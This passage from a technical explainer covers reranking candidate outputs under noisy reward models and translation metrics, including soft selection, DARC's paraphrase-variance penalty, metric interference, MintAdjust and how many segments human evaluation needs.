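Here $r_i$ is the score of candidate $h_i$, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the choice depends on the scores. When $\tau$ is near zero, the method behaves like best-of-N, and at very high temperatures it picks almost evenly among the candidates.

Suppose a bad response has an inflated score of 5.0 and three good ones score 4.0, 3.8 and 3.7. Best-of-N always picks the bad one. Soft selection picks it 52% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 33% at a temperature of 3. But if the top response really is the best, soft selection passes it over just as often as it would a bad one. Soft selection also fails if the error is large enough. If the bad response scored 15, it would still be chosen 93% of the time at a temperature of 3.

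Best-of-Poisson, a related method by Khalaf and colleagues, makes the number of candidates random. *DARC* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses for comparison a version that takes a random subset of 16 candidates, about 12 on average, and outputs the highest-scoring one. A candidate with a hugely inflated score still enters the subset and wins about 73% of the time.

### Scoring several versions of the same response

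DARC, a method from Zou and colleagues, checks whether a score depends on wording, which the methods so far don't do. It makes eight copies of each response, with edits meant to keep the content and style, and the reward model scores the original and the copies. A response with a high average score and little variation is a safer choice than one whose score falls when its wording changes.

A simple version of the rule averages the scores and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation:

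$$\text{score}(y) = \text{mean} - \lambda \cdot \text{standard deviation}$$

Suppose the reward model scores response A at 8.0 and response B at 6.0, so best-of-N chooses A. The system then scores five paraphrases of each response. The last column of the table uses $\lambda = 1$.

| Response | Scores of five paraphrases | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
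| A | 7.0, 4.5, 6.5, 5.0, 7.0 | 6.0 | 1.17 | 4.83 |
| B | 6.0, 5.9, 5.6, 5.8, 5.7 | 5.8 | 0.16 | 5.64 |

Averaging removes most of A's lead, which depended on A's original wording. Subtracting the standard deviation then puts B first, as would subtracting any multiple of it above about 0.2.

DARC's main rule uses a different formula, called the entropic value:

$$V = -\frac{1}{\beta}\log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\beta r_i}\right)$$

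The $r_i$ are the scores of the $n$ versions, and a larger $\beta$ gives low scores more weight. With $\beta = 1$, A gets 5.46 and B gets 5.79, so B again ranks higher.

#### Which errors remain?

Averaging over paraphrases reduces both false bonuses and false penalties, as long as they depend on the wording. Subtracting an extra penalty for variation works less well for false penalties, because it can lower the score of a good response further. Suppose a good response gets 3 in one wording and 6 in four others. Its average is 5.4, enough to beat a mediocre response that always gets 5. Subtracting the standard deviation of 1.34 lowers the good response's score to 4.06, so it loses. A developer mainly worried about false penalties may do better with the average alone.

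The method also can't detect an error that stays the same in every paraphrase. If a response has the wrong year and the reward model gives every version 6.0, its scores don't vary and it beats both A and B. The method can similarly miss a reward model's tendency to overrate long answers if all the copies are long. Zou and colleagues therefore also tried edits that standardise length, formatting and apologetic phrases. As with any test based on paraphrases, an edit that accidentally changes the content can make a good response look unstable.

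#### Treating small gaps as ties

A variant called DARC-ε takes responses whose entropic value is within 0.25 of the best and outputs the one whose scores vary least. It treats small gaps as ties, which makes sense when the scorer's errors are larger than the gaps.

Rounding the scores would also create ties, but less consistently. Rounding to the nearest 0.5 separates 5.74 from 5.76, which become 5.5 and 6.0, but ties 5.76 with 6.24, which both become 6.0. Measuring each score's distance from the best score avoids this problem. Neither approach can recover a difference in meaning that the scorer missed, so if a right answer and a wrong one are tied, the tie-break has to tell them apart.

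#### How well did it work?

With 16 responses from Llama-3.1-8B on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts, DARC-ε lowered the average reward slightly, from 4.53 to 4.46, and reduced the variation across edited copies from 6.50 to 5.29. The lower variation isn't independent evidence of better answers, because the method chooses responses for low variation.

In a test with human ratings from 0 to 10, DARC-ε averaged 8.08, compared with 7.82 for a version of pessimistic scoring, 7.79 for Best-of-Poisson and 7.56 for ordinary best-of-N. Zou and colleagues describe a set-up in which one group of raters supplied the scores for selection and another group judged the selected responses. If the test was run this way, the results support choosing responses that people agree on, but don't show whether edited copies are a good substitute for several raters.

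Other evidence on that question is encouraging but indirect. Human raters tended to disagree more on prompts with more variation across the edited copies. The rank correlation was 0.65, falling to 0.41 after accounting for average reward and response length. People can disagree about an answer for good reasons, so the correlation doesn't show that variation identifies scoring errors.

Running time is less of an obstacle. Zou and colleagues report that using eight copies made the whole process only about 2% slower, because generating the candidates took most of the time.

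### Checking whether the output improved

A developer who changes the selection rule needs to know whether the texts are better. The earlier results with COMET and BLEURT showed that a second metric is not an independent check.

Kovacs and colleagues found that human raters judged translations chosen with MetricX-QE to be worse than those from greedy decoding. Yet six other metrics, including XCOMET-XXL and all three versions of CometKiwi, gave the MetricX-QE choices better average scores. Another seven, including COMET-22, BLEURT and chrF, gave them worse scores. A developer who looked only at XCOMET and CometKiwi would have seen better scores from two separate metrics and wrongly concluded that the translations had improved.

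Reranking with an ensemble of metrics may improve the output, but it makes the output harder to evaluate because the metrics used for selection can no longer serve as independent checks. Even a metric left out of the ensemble can rank the results wrongly. Outputs selected with MetricX averaged 85.5 on XCOMET-XXL, compared with 85.2 for those selected with a ten-metric ensemble, although human raters favoured the ensemble's outputs.

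#### Adjusting an inflated score

MintAdjust, Pombal and colleagues' correction for metric interference, replaces the COMET score with one predicted from other metrics.

Suppose MBR with COMET raises a system's COMET score by 1.2 points, but in ordinary translations the changes in the other metrics would go with a rise of only 0.5. MintAdjust would then credit the system with about 0.5 and treat the remaining 0.7 as inflation. But if COMET's mistakes have also raised the other metrics' scores, the 0.5 estimate is too high. This may be one reason the adjustment improved agreement with human rankings so little in the test on the Tower system.

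#### When are human ratings needed?

Automatic metrics are most useful for comparing systems that don't use a scorer to select outputs. Human ratings matter most when only one system reranks, when the two rerank with different metrics, or when learned metrics improve while chrF falls. Comparing numbers and names directly with the source can find many errors with less effort than human rating, though people still need to check the flagged cases.

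A small human evaluation can easily miss a real difference. Suppose the difference in MQM penalty between two systems has a standard deviation of 4 points from one segment to the next. With 400 segments, the standard error of the average difference is

$$\frac{4}{\sqrt{400}} = 0.2$$

so only differences larger than about 0.4 points would stand out clearly. With 100 segments, the threshold would be about 0.8. Results for a single category of text are therefore much less certain than the overall result.

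Kovacs and colleagues had the same person rate all versions of a segment, which prevents a strict rater from penalising only one system but doesn't make that person consistent. For the Chinese sentence about the seller, the rater found no error in a translation that said the item "was not ready yet", but took off 5 points for accuracy from another that said it "is not yet ready". A second rater for each segment would help show whether such a difference comes from the translations or the rating.
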